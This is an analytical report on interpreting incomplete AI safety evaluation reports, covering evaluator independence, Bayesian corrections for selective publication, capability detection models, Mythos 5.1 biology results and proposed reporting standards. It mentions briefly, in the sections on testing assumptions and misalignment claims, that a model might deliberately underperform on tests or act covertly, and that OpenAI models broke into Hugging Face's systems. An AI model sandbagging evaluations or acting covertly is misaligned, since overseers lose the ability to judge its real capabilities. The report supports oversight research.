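Critics doubt that an evaluator can be independent of a company that gives it access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety and wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement raises questions about independent oversight. A reader commented below the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

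METR's dependence on AI companies for cooperation is a bigger problem than its financial ties to them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. METR does list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it free model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. For the acceleration assessment, it used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. METR benefits from these tokens, but losing them would hurt it far less than a company's refusal to cooperate.

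METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. METR still stands by its conclusions, and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

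The terms have also varied between projects. For the summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version. For the October review, Anthropic had a veto. For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. The last arrangement is clearly better for readers, though it coincided with by far the heaviest redactions.

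If an evaluator's ties to a developer make it lenient, its reassurances deserve much less trust, but its warnings deserve slightly more. Suppose a reader thinks that Heron is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and an evaluator with no ties to its developer is right 90% of the time, whether a model is dangerous or harmless. If that evaluator says Heron is harmless, there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and if the evaluator says it is dangerous, there is a 90% chance. Now suppose that a lenient evaluator clears 95% of harmless models but also 40% of dangerous ones. After a reassuring verdict, the chance that Heron is dangerous is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%. After an alarming verdict, it is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%.

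By this reasoning, the October finding that Anthropic's monitoring was weak deserves more trust than METR's agreement that the risk was low. The acceleration assessment is harder to judge, because it is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. A doubling in the rate of progress is alarming for safety. But the company was about to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down because of this kind of acceleration. Investors and supporters of a slowdown might both have welcomed METR's result, for opposite reasons. There is no sign that this influenced METR, but its finding can't be treated as an admission against Anthropic's interest.

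### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should aim to publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their verdicts. The essay came out in September, before the acceleration assessment, and responds to proposals for evaluators to "verify" companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks these proposals come too early because the study of how people might lose control of AI is young, there are no settled ways of measuring the danger, and most of what companies say about it is too vague to confirm or refute. The essay recommends that outsiders investigate the important questions themselves and show what they find, as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust it to get every difficult judgement right.

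Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they can rarely do in private for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

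The last of these is the best answer to the worry about METR's independence. Nobody can inspect METR's motives, but they don't need to if the evidence is public, because critics can then point out where METR read it too leniently. If the data is redacted, they can't tell a lenient reading from a fair one.

Cotra counts it as a benefit that other companies could learn from the evidence, but Anthropic sees a risk in this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. It is useful for rivals to learn how to monitor a model, but dangerous for them to learn how to train a better one faster. Cotra's argument is therefore much stronger for the examples of weak monitoring that Anthropic left out of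 its August report than for the internal research data behind the acceleration estimate. Withholding that data may serve both Anthropic's commercial interest and the public interest, though outsiders have to take the company's word that each redaction was needed.

Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time rule out complete openness. METR's investigation of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the investigation about as well as its authors can, a claim no one could make about the acceleration assessment.

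### Why these cases can't set a correction for everyone

METR's findings can't be turned into a rule of thumb, such as treating every developer's model as somewhat more dangerous than its report suggests. Turner and colleagues could calculate a correction because they had the full list of trials and an effect size for each one, both as published and in the files. METR hasn't listed all the tests a company ran and marked which ones were published, so nobody can work out how much more likely reassuring results were to be published than alarming ones. Its findings are also mostly judgements, such as "weaker than the public evidence suggested", which can't be averaged.

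The cases are also few and closely related. Suppose METR had examined four unrelated developers and found the hidden evidence more worrying than the public evidence at every one. The true share of developers for which this holds could still be as low as 47%, because at that share there would be about a 5% chance of getting the same result at all four. In fact, most of the detailed findings concern a single company over a few months, and the two November publications draw on much of the same data. The findings are also mostly about misalignment and AI research, and how a company reports on those topics may be a poor guide to how it reports on biological weapons, where the security reasons for silence are stronger.

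Anthropic also chose to allow METR's review. A company that expects embarrassing findings has more reason to refuse, so the gap between the public and private records could be larger at companies that have never allowed such a review. The gap could also be smaller if a company has run so few tests that it has little to withhold. Published reviews may be a selected sample too, since a company with a veto could block an unwelcome one and the public might never hear of it.

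Antidepressants were a much easier case than AI evaluations because there was one regulator, one kind of outcome, and companies that all wanted the same answer. Even so, the right correction ranged from 10% to 41% depending on the drug.

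## How does a reader get from an incomplete report to a judgement of risk?

No single correction suits every developer, so readers have to decide how much each report should change their minds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can help if readers apply it to the chance that the developer would publish this particular report. That chance depends on both the test results and the developer's rule for choosing which results to report.

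### The chance of seeing this report

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Heron is dangerous. A test gives a reassuring result with probability 0.3 if Heron is dangerous and 0.9 if it is harmless. If the developer ran one test and would have published the result either way, a reassuring result lowers the chance of danger to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 = 7.7%.

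Now suppose the developer ran five independent tests and publishes one reassuring result whenever it has any. Readers see the same single score as before, but the relevant probability is now the chance that at least one of the five tests reassures. That is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, for a dangerous model, and almost 100% for a harmless one. The chance that Heron is dangerous is therefore

(0.2 × 0.83) / (0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 1.00) = 17%.

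A dangerous model would lead to this report nearly as often as a harmless one, so the report should hardly change anyone's mind.

| Tests run | Chance of this report if Heron is dangerous | Chance of this report if Heron is harmless | Chance that Heron is dangerous, given the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 66% | 99.9% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 83% | almost 100% | 17.2% |
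| 10 | 97% | almost 100% | 19.5% |

A different selection rule can reverse the conclusion. If readers know that the developer ran five tests and publishes every reassuring result, but only one appears, then the other four must have been alarming. The probability of exactly one reassuring result in five is 36% for a dangerous model and 0.045% for a harmless one, so the chance that Heron is dangerous rises to 99.5%.

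Readers rarely know how many tests a developer ran or how it chose which results to publish, but they can average over the possibilities. For example, a reader might assume that the developer was equally likely to have run one test or five, and that it publishes one reassuring result if it has any. The chance of seeing the report is then 57% if the model is dangerous and 95% if it is harmless, so the chance that Heron is dangerous is about 13%.

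The quality of the test matters as much as the selection of results. Suppose the developer's elicitation was so poor that a dangerous model would get a reassuring result 80% of the time instead of 30%. After one reassuring test, the chance that the model is dangerous would still be 18%, even with no selective reporting.

### Tests that fail together

If the developer ran five tests and published all five results, and all were reassuring, the chance that Heron is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. A dangerous model would produce five reassuring results with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and a harmless one would do so with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%.

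This figure is far too low if the tests share a flaw. The same staff often run all of a developer's tests on the same variant, with similar tools and token limits. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw that makes every test reassuring whatever Heron can do. To keep each single test as informative as before, we assume that without the flaw a dangerous model gets a reassuring result 22% of the time and a harmless one 89%. Five reassuring results then leave a 4% chance that Heron is dangerous, about forty times the original figure.

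More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. In this example the chance of danger never falls below about 3.6%, which it reaches after three reassuring results. After 20 in a row it has risen back to 12%. Sound tests would probably have given at least one false alarm by then, so an unbroken run suggests that the flaw is real.

Counting groups of tests that could mislead for the same reason is therefore more useful than counting individual tests. Five quizzes on one variant of a model might count as little more than one test, while a quiz, an expert's attempt to plan an attack and an outsider's test with different tools could count as nearly three.

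### The assumptions behind a reassuring test

The 0.3 in these calculations is a judgement about how often a test would miss a dangerous model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three assumptions that must hold for a reassuring result on an existing model to support a claim of safety. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Their test tasks must be good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, so that a model that fails a test can't do the dangerous task another way. And the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability.

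If any of these assumptions fails badly, a dangerous model will produce a reassuring result about as often as a harmless one, so the result will provide almost no evidence about risk. The second assumption is in doubt for the DNA-screening test. Anthropic acknowledged that the test's automatic scoring may reject some valid designs and pass some that would not work biologically, so Mythos 5.1's poor score deserves little weight.

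Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify these assumptions when assessing misuse, if they know enough about attackers and have better access to the model than attackers do. They are more pessimistic about justifying them for a model acting on its own, because it might find a method people had not considered or deliberately underperform on the tests.

They add seven assumptions for claims about future models. One is that evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the next models could cause harm. Three concern how evaluators choose and test "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Another is that the gap between precursor and dangerous abilities, measured in training compute, is wide enough for someone to notice the precursors and stop. The last two are that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable and that their forecasts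 are accurate. Nobody can yet guarantee that the gap exists, so a reassuring report on Heron is only limited evidence that its successor will be safe.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that inferring anything beyond the specific tests isn't appropriate without justified assumptions. That is stricter than Bayes' rule requires. Someone who doubts the elicitation can use 0.8 instead of 0.3 and still learn a little, though they will need to justify 0.8 too.

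### Gaps in the harder tests

A successful test sets a lower bound on what a model can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how far that bound lags behind the truth as models improve. They place danger on a single scale, and let r be the rate at which tests detect danger at each level of it. If the model's true level is y, the chance that the tests detect nothing above a lower level z is

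exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from z to y.

When r is constant, this is exp(−r(y − z)), and the highest level detected is on average about 1/r below the true level. If r is 0.5 per unit of danger, the average shortfall is about two units.

In the paper's examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and a threshold is set at 5. With a rate of 0.5 throughout, the chance of never detecting that a model has crossed the threshold, even once it reaches level 10, is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If evaluators run out of resources to build harder tests and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, this chance rises to about 41%. It exceeds 80% when Bova and colleagues move the threshold past the point where testing drops off.

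Putting all the effort into the hardest tests keeps the estimate far too low while models approach the threshold, so policymakers may be unprepared when a test finally detects the danger. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the current frontier with more severe ones.

The model extends to selective publication. If each detection has a 50% chance of reaching the public, whatever the level of danger, the detection rate for readers is half the developer's. With r at 0.5, the average shortfall doubles to four units, and the chance that readers see no evidence of a crossing by level 10 rises from 8% to 29%. If the developer instead withholds everything above level 6 for security reasons, that chance is 61%, and it stays there however dangerous the AI model becomes.

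These numbers are illustrative. The model assumes that tests never give false alarms, and nobody has measured r for real tests of weapons or hacking ability. It still gives readers a reason to compare a report's hardest test with the threshold, since a long list of easy tests does little to show whether an AI model has crossed it.

### From capability to risk

A dangerous ability causes harm only if somebody uses it, or if the model uses it on its own. For misuse, a rough estimate of the number of successful attacks a year is

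C × N × B × S,

where C is the chance that the model has the ability, N is the number of people a year who would try to use it for an attack, B is the share who get past the safeguards, and S is how much the ability adds to each one's chance of success. Model reports mostly provide evidence about C.

Suppose, for illustration, that N is 10, B is 5% and S is 1%. If C is 7.7%, the risk is about 1 in 2,600 a year. If correcting for selective publication raises C to 17%, the risk is about 1 in 1,200 a year. But if somebody steals the model's weights and removes the safeguards, B becomes 100%, and the risk is about 1 in 130 a year even with C at 7.7%. In this example, a mistake about the safeguards changes the risk estimate much more than a mistake about the selection rule.

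N and S depend on the threat model, an account of who might attack and how. Many more people have a basic science degree than belong to a well-funded weapons team, so N should be larger for Anthropic's CB-1 threshold than for CB-2. But a well-funded team may be better at stealing weights or bypassing safeguards.

Exposure can change even if the model doesn't. Shortly before launching Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply to use it. Wider access gives more people with bad intentions a chance to use the model, unless the vetting keeps them all out.

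Risks from a model acting on its own need a different argument. In its August risk report, Anthropic divided its case on misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the company's protections would probably prevent a catastrophe, and that its threat modelling is sufficient. This layout lets readers see which claims the conclusion depends on, even where they lack the evidence to check them.

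Safeguards often have several layers, and a test of the finished product may not reveal that one is missing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, with the separate biological filters switched off. Unlike comparable versions of earlier models, this variant rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the problem.

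### Do developers now explain their conclusions?

In spring 2025, the leading American developers seldom explained why their scores implied safety or what would change their minds. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model scored close to the maximum on one of four biological tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 below its threshold.

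Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger biological safeguards it had given Claude Opus 4. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was the weaker model, but a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. Anthropic also ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities, although for its hardest network attack tests it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already succeeded on two of the three networks.

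OpenAI's cyber results had a similar gap. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and the company judged this insufficient without saying what score would have been enough.

By late 2026 the explanations had improved. The biology part of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of High capability, tests of Critical capability, and tests that are only informational, so readers can see which threshold, if any, each test bears on. OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

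Some of the newer tests in the GPT-6.2 system card are harder to interpret. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model estimates whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. OpenAI calls it exploratory, so it may have had little influence on the rating.

Anthropic now names the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, which is an improvement on comparing it with a stronger model. But it has not said how many of those weaknesses would have to shrink, or by how much, for its verdict to change. The problem persisted in the next release, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what kind of higher score would have crossed the threshold.

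### Reading the biology results for Mythos 5.1

The chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 is detailed enough to show how these methods work on a real report.

| Evidence | What Anthropic published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Virology tests | 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks, against a benchmark of 0.80; 0.58 on the virology quiz, against 0.221 for experts | Which scores come from the earlier helpful-only variant |
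| RNA and virus-shell design tests | Eight attempts per condition, with time and token limits | A curve of score against budget |
| Expert red-teaming | Ratings on a defined scale from 0 to 4 | A clear total of experts; ratings for the final version |
| Tabletop exercise | A comparison of specialist and generalist teams | The teams' scores; a group working without the model |
| Uplift trials | A mention among the methods and in the conclusions | Separate results |

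Anthropic set benchmarks of "notable capability" for these tests. Mythos 5.1 passed them on all the virology tests, passed the lower of two benchmarks on the RNA task, and beat a specialised protein model at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble. The only automated test on which it clearly fell short was DNA screening. Anthropic describes the RNA and virus-shell tests as necessary but insufficient early indicators, the first of the ability to design new biological sequences and the second of the ability to predict the properties of new virus shells. Designing a new weapon would take much more than these skills, so good scores do little to establish the risk, and the verdict depends mainly on human judgement.

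The experts' ratings are moderately reassuring. Biologists gave the model's help a median of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it 0, so the result depends a lot on whom the company asks. Anthropic reports that no expert it tested has given any model a 4, which would mean that the model was as helpful as a world-leading expert. This statement covers all the experts, so if it is true, the company can't have hidden a top rating.

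The tabletop exercise is less reassuring. Five teams, each with the model and a specialist in using such models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace scarce specialists, so this result is a warning sign, though a weak one, because the plans existed only on paper and the exercise didn't include the few world-class experts whom the threshold describes.

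An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but notes that the human-run tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. It also argues that the RNA test was unfair to the model, which had a million tokens, costing about $50, while people had two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources. At the wages they quote, $150 to $250 an hour, people would have had six to 15 times as much, before counting the model's use of a specialised chip. Mythos 5.1 did better when Anthropic gave it two million tokens, more time and eight graded reports from an older model, though it is unclear how much each contributed.

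Participants in the red-teaming generally used the earlier helpful-only variant, which could have affected every expert's rating. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses behind its verdict were worse in that variant. It saw similar weaknesses in the final version, but acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence. It also found that better prompts and software partly fixed the weaknesses, although the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

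A rough calculation shows how much the lack of a top rating should lower a reader's estimate of risk. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that Mythos 5.1 had CB-2 capabilities, that eight experts tested it, and that each had a 30% chance of giving such a model a 4. Assume that a weaker model would never get a 4. All eight would miss a CB-2 model with probability 0.7⁸, or 5.8%, so the chance that the model had CB-2 capabilities falls to about 0.6%. If there was also a 20% chance that the tested variant was too weak for any expert to notice those capabilities, the figure is 2.7%, or 9.5% if the initial chance was 30% instead of 10%. These inputs are guesses, but only quite pessimistic ones would imply that the model had probably crossed the threshold.

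Anthropic's decision to treat Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities would stand whatever the missing results were. The model's successes on the virology tests would still count if it had failed other tests, and more successes would only strengthen the case for safeguards.

The model probably falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but the published evidence can't rule out that it has crossed it. Anthropic said it was somewhat uncertain of this judgement. For the earlier Mythos 5, it had called the same judgement "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

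Anthropic also judged that its protections make the catastrophic risk from known weapons low but not negligible. The protections include filters that check conversations as they happen, limits on access, and security against theft of the weights. The card's biology pages do not say how often attackers get past them, and refer readers to the risk report for the reasoning. If the protections work, the risk could be low even if the model is much more capable than estimated, but not if somebody also steals the weights.

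A mistake about CB-2 would matter less because Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than its weaker models. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out, in discussing Mythos 5, that many decisions about protection come before a model clearly crosses a threshold.

The results for Mythos 5.2, as Mowshowitz quotes them, follow the same pattern. In a new tabletop exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans were still unlikely to work.

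## Which reporting rules would make published results more informative?

Readers of a model report usually have to guess how many tests the developer ran, and whether it decided how to interpret the results before or after seeing them. A developer could disclose both without revealing anything dangerous. Several groups have proposed rules that would help, and medicine has tried some of the same rules in thousands of clinical trials.

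### Registering tests in advance

A developer registers a test before running it by recording in a public list what the test measures, which model will take it, how many attempts the model will get and how the staff will score them. Readers can then see when a result is missing and which score the developer meant to report, so the developer can't switch from the average to the lowest score without readers being able to tell. Some drug companies made a similar switch when they swapped the main outcomes of their antidepressant trials.

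Registration helps even if nobody forces the developer to publish, because readers are much surer that a result exists once a registered test's planned date has passed. In the earlier example of safety scores between 0 and 1, developers hid every score below 0.41 when readers thought there was a 50% chance that a result existed, but only scores below 0.09 when readers were 99% sure.

This rule is easier to get around in AI than in medicine. A clinical trial needs patients and often takes years, but a developer can run an automated hacking test in an afternoon. It could try five tests privately, register the one that gave a reassuring result and run it again. The public record would look complete, but readers would learn little more from it than from one reassuring result picked from five, which in the earlier example lowered the chance of danger only from 20% to 17%. Dai and colleagues also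 showed in theory that registering a single test leaves readers wondering about others.

The best defence against selective reporting is to register the tests before the final version of the model exists, because nobody can have tested that version yet. The developer may still have tried the tests on an earlier checkpoint, so it should have to list those attempts too.

Public records show no sign that AI developers preregister their tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models into one database, and the field for a preregistration link was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Preregistration may be less rare than this suggests, because neither of the database's two main sources has a place to record it.

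### Publishing the number of tests and runs

A reader who knows how many runs the developer made can often correct for the developer's choice of which one to report. If Heron scored 29% on its 50-task hacking test and this was the lowest of ten independent runs, the best estimate of its true success rate is about 40%. Knowing the total number of tests also helps, because the reader can then put an upper limit on how many alarming results could be missing.

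STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires only the number of runs behind the published figures. A developer that ran a test 30 times and chose ten to publish could truthfully write that its average came from ten runs. A small change would fix this by requiring the developer to state how many runs it made, including those on other variants, and how it chose the ones it published.

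Developers would need to define clearly what counts as a run. Software crashes, and staff often make short trial runs to check that a test works, so a raw total could be misleading. A developer could instead report that it started 30 runs, lost 8 to crashes, discarded 12 because of a faulty tool and used 10. Readers could then ask whether the 12 discarded runs had unusually high scores. Testing software can record most of this automatically.

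STREAM requires developers to report results under alternative conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or to state that they did no such tests. In a made-up example, McCaslin and colleagues show a model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra software, and 63.7% with a larger budget and the best of five attempts. A reader who saw only the first score would underestimate the model's best score by about 16 points. But the requirement covers only major variations that matter for safety, so a developer could still omit repeated runs under the same conditions.

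Another of their examples mentions 12 threat scenarios that the fictional developer tested but could not describe in detail for security reasons. Readers then know that the results exist and how many there are, which is much better than not mentioning them at all.

### Committing to a plan that stays secret

Some test plans are too sensitive to publish, and a public list of questions could end up in a model's training data. A developer can still prove later that it had a fixed plan if it publishes a cryptographic hash of the plan beforehand. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and in practice nobody can construct a second file that gives the same string.

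The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes down its tests, number of runs, scoring rules and thresholds, and adds a long random number to the file.
2. It publishes the hash with a date.
3. It runs the tests.
4. It shows the original file to the public or to a trusted evaluator, who computes the hash again and checks that it matches.

The random number prevents people from guessing the file's contents. Without it, if the only secret were whether the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%, anyone could hash all three versions of the file and see which one matched.

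A matching hash proves that the plan existed when the hash was published and has not changed since. It doesn't prove that the developer followed the plan, or that the developer had only one. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of ten plans with ten different thresholds, then reveal only one that its model passed. A public register that allows one plan per model, with dated amendments, would prevent this.

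Hashes can also protect a log of results. If each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, and the developer publishes the latest hash every week, an auditor who later receives the log can tell whether anyone has deleted or changed an old result. The auditor can't detect a test that nobody entered without comparing the log with other evidence, such as records of computer use.

### Saying what would change the verdict

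STREAM asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion about a model's risk. For full marks, they must also say whether they registered that statement publicly or with a credible third party before testing. None of the three reports in last year's audit met this requirement.

The standard's example shows how much a reader could learn from such a rule. The fictional developer tells the British and American government AI institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold:

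- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests show a major increase in threat for at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel wants stronger safeguards.

If the developer then leaves the risk level unchanged, readers know that at most two conditions held, even if it publishes none of the five results. Without the rule, they would know only that the developer wasn't worried enough to act.

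A fixed rule also shows which tests could change the verdict. If no score on a test could have changed it, a reassuring score gives little reason to accept the verdict. Developers should still be able to depart from the rule, because a test can turn out to be faulty or reveal a danger that nobody had considered. STREAM allows developers to change their interpretation as long as they acknowledge the change, which lets readers judge the reason.

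### What the proposed standards ask for

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, covering a test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, comparisons with people, and the interpretation of the results. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society when developing it. A developer gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Some of the more unusual criteria concern how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. The score measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a report on badly designed tests can still get full marks.

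Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a much shorter summary, based on their review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting. A card lists the languages and kinds of input tested and gives each benchmark's score, scoring method and prompt style. It has separate sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. Developers should also provide a way for others to challenge their claims and a timetable for replying.

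The sample card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base has 11 capability results and "N.A" in the safety section. The "N.A" is useful because it makes the gap obvious, but it could mean either that Alibaba ran no safety tests or that it ran some and didn't publish them. Replacing "N.A" with a choice between "not run" and "not published" would make the card much more informative with almost no extra work.

The similarly named Evaluation Cards proposal of 2026 has a longer checklist, which Ghosh and colleagues compiled from 730 recommendations in 52 papers. Its transparency section addresses the file drawer directly, with questions about what legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication and how the evaluators dealt with the risk of selective reporting or unreported evaluations. Other questions cover whether anyone ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results,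 and whether the evaluators used a device such as a hash of a private preregistration.

| Does it ask for: | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of runs behind a score? | Yes | No | Yes |
| A record of every run? | No | No | Yes, in preserved logs |
| Results that would change the conclusion? | Yes | No | Yes, fixed before the run |
| Tests that were run but not reported? | Only under alternative conditions | No | Yes |
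| A substitute for sensitive details? | A statement from an independent party | No | Restricted access or a hash |

The Evaluation Cards checklist is the most useful of the three for judging selection, but its question about unreported tests is open-ended, so a developer could answer that it takes selective reporting seriously. A question that asked for a number would be harder to evade.

The online tool that accompanies the checklist can't fill this gap, because it collects only published results and flags problems in them, such as missing settings or conflicting scores. In its data, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of combinations of model and benchmark, which shows how rarely outsiders check a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

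### Giving sensitive details to fewer people

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on biological tests divides information into three tiers by who may see it: the public, trusted networks such as government agencies and other developers, or only those responsible for protecting the model. It puts training data, private test sets and the model's specific weaknesses in the most restricted tier.

These tiers are a sensible way to keep dangerous details from attackers, but several depend on the result. The models tested, sample tasks, analysis methods and main findings are normally public, but a developer may restrict them if the results are alarming, so a missing finding is itself a warning sign.

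Developers could avoid this by choosing the tier before they run the test. If a developer decides in advance to keep a virology score private, readers can't infer from its silence whether the score was high or low. The drawback is that some reassuring scores would stay private too. Public benchmark results don't need this rule, because the Forum recommends publishing them in full whatever the scores are.

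The Forum also suggests that a developer could share a specific weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Publishing after a fixed delay would be a good rule for many other results too, since readers could eventually check how well the first report had represented the full record.

STREAM lets a developer omit sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement for the report. As with the redaction statements in METR's reviews, readers have to trust someone who has seen more than they have. The statement would be far more valuable if the independent party also checked a complete list of tests, because otherwise it covers only what the developer chose to share.

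### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments their framework requires, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

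The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This requirement partly covers models that never get a public report. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it.

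Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework, so it largely decides which assessments it must summarise. It does not have to report how many tests or runs it made. But the act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could discourage a company from publishing one reassuring result while hiding several alarming ones.

California is still working out how to apply SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November, Singer and colleagues (2026) say it is still an open question how detailed the frameworks should be, and note that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They describe the approach as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify it. A list of all the tests a company ran would make that verification much easier.

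The EU's rules go further, but most of the reporting they require is not public. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models before putting it on the market.

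That report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risk, along with how the company elicited and scored them. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice stops the company from picking flattering examples, but if one output in ten is alarming, five samples have only a 41% chance of including at least one.

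The code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring the full record, because it requires all relevant results instead of summaries. But the company still first decides what is relevant, and the code doesn't require it to list every abandoned run. The public gets much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders may therefore have to rely on the AI Office to notice what is missing.

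### How well has trial registration worked?

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify whose results were due by 16 September 2019 under detailed rules that took effect in 2017. Of these 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time, 964 had reported late, and 1,523 (36%) had posted nothing.

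The regulator could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. At $10,000 each, fines for the unreported trials could have totaled about $15 million a day, but DeVito and colleagues found no sign of enforcement. The share of trials reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

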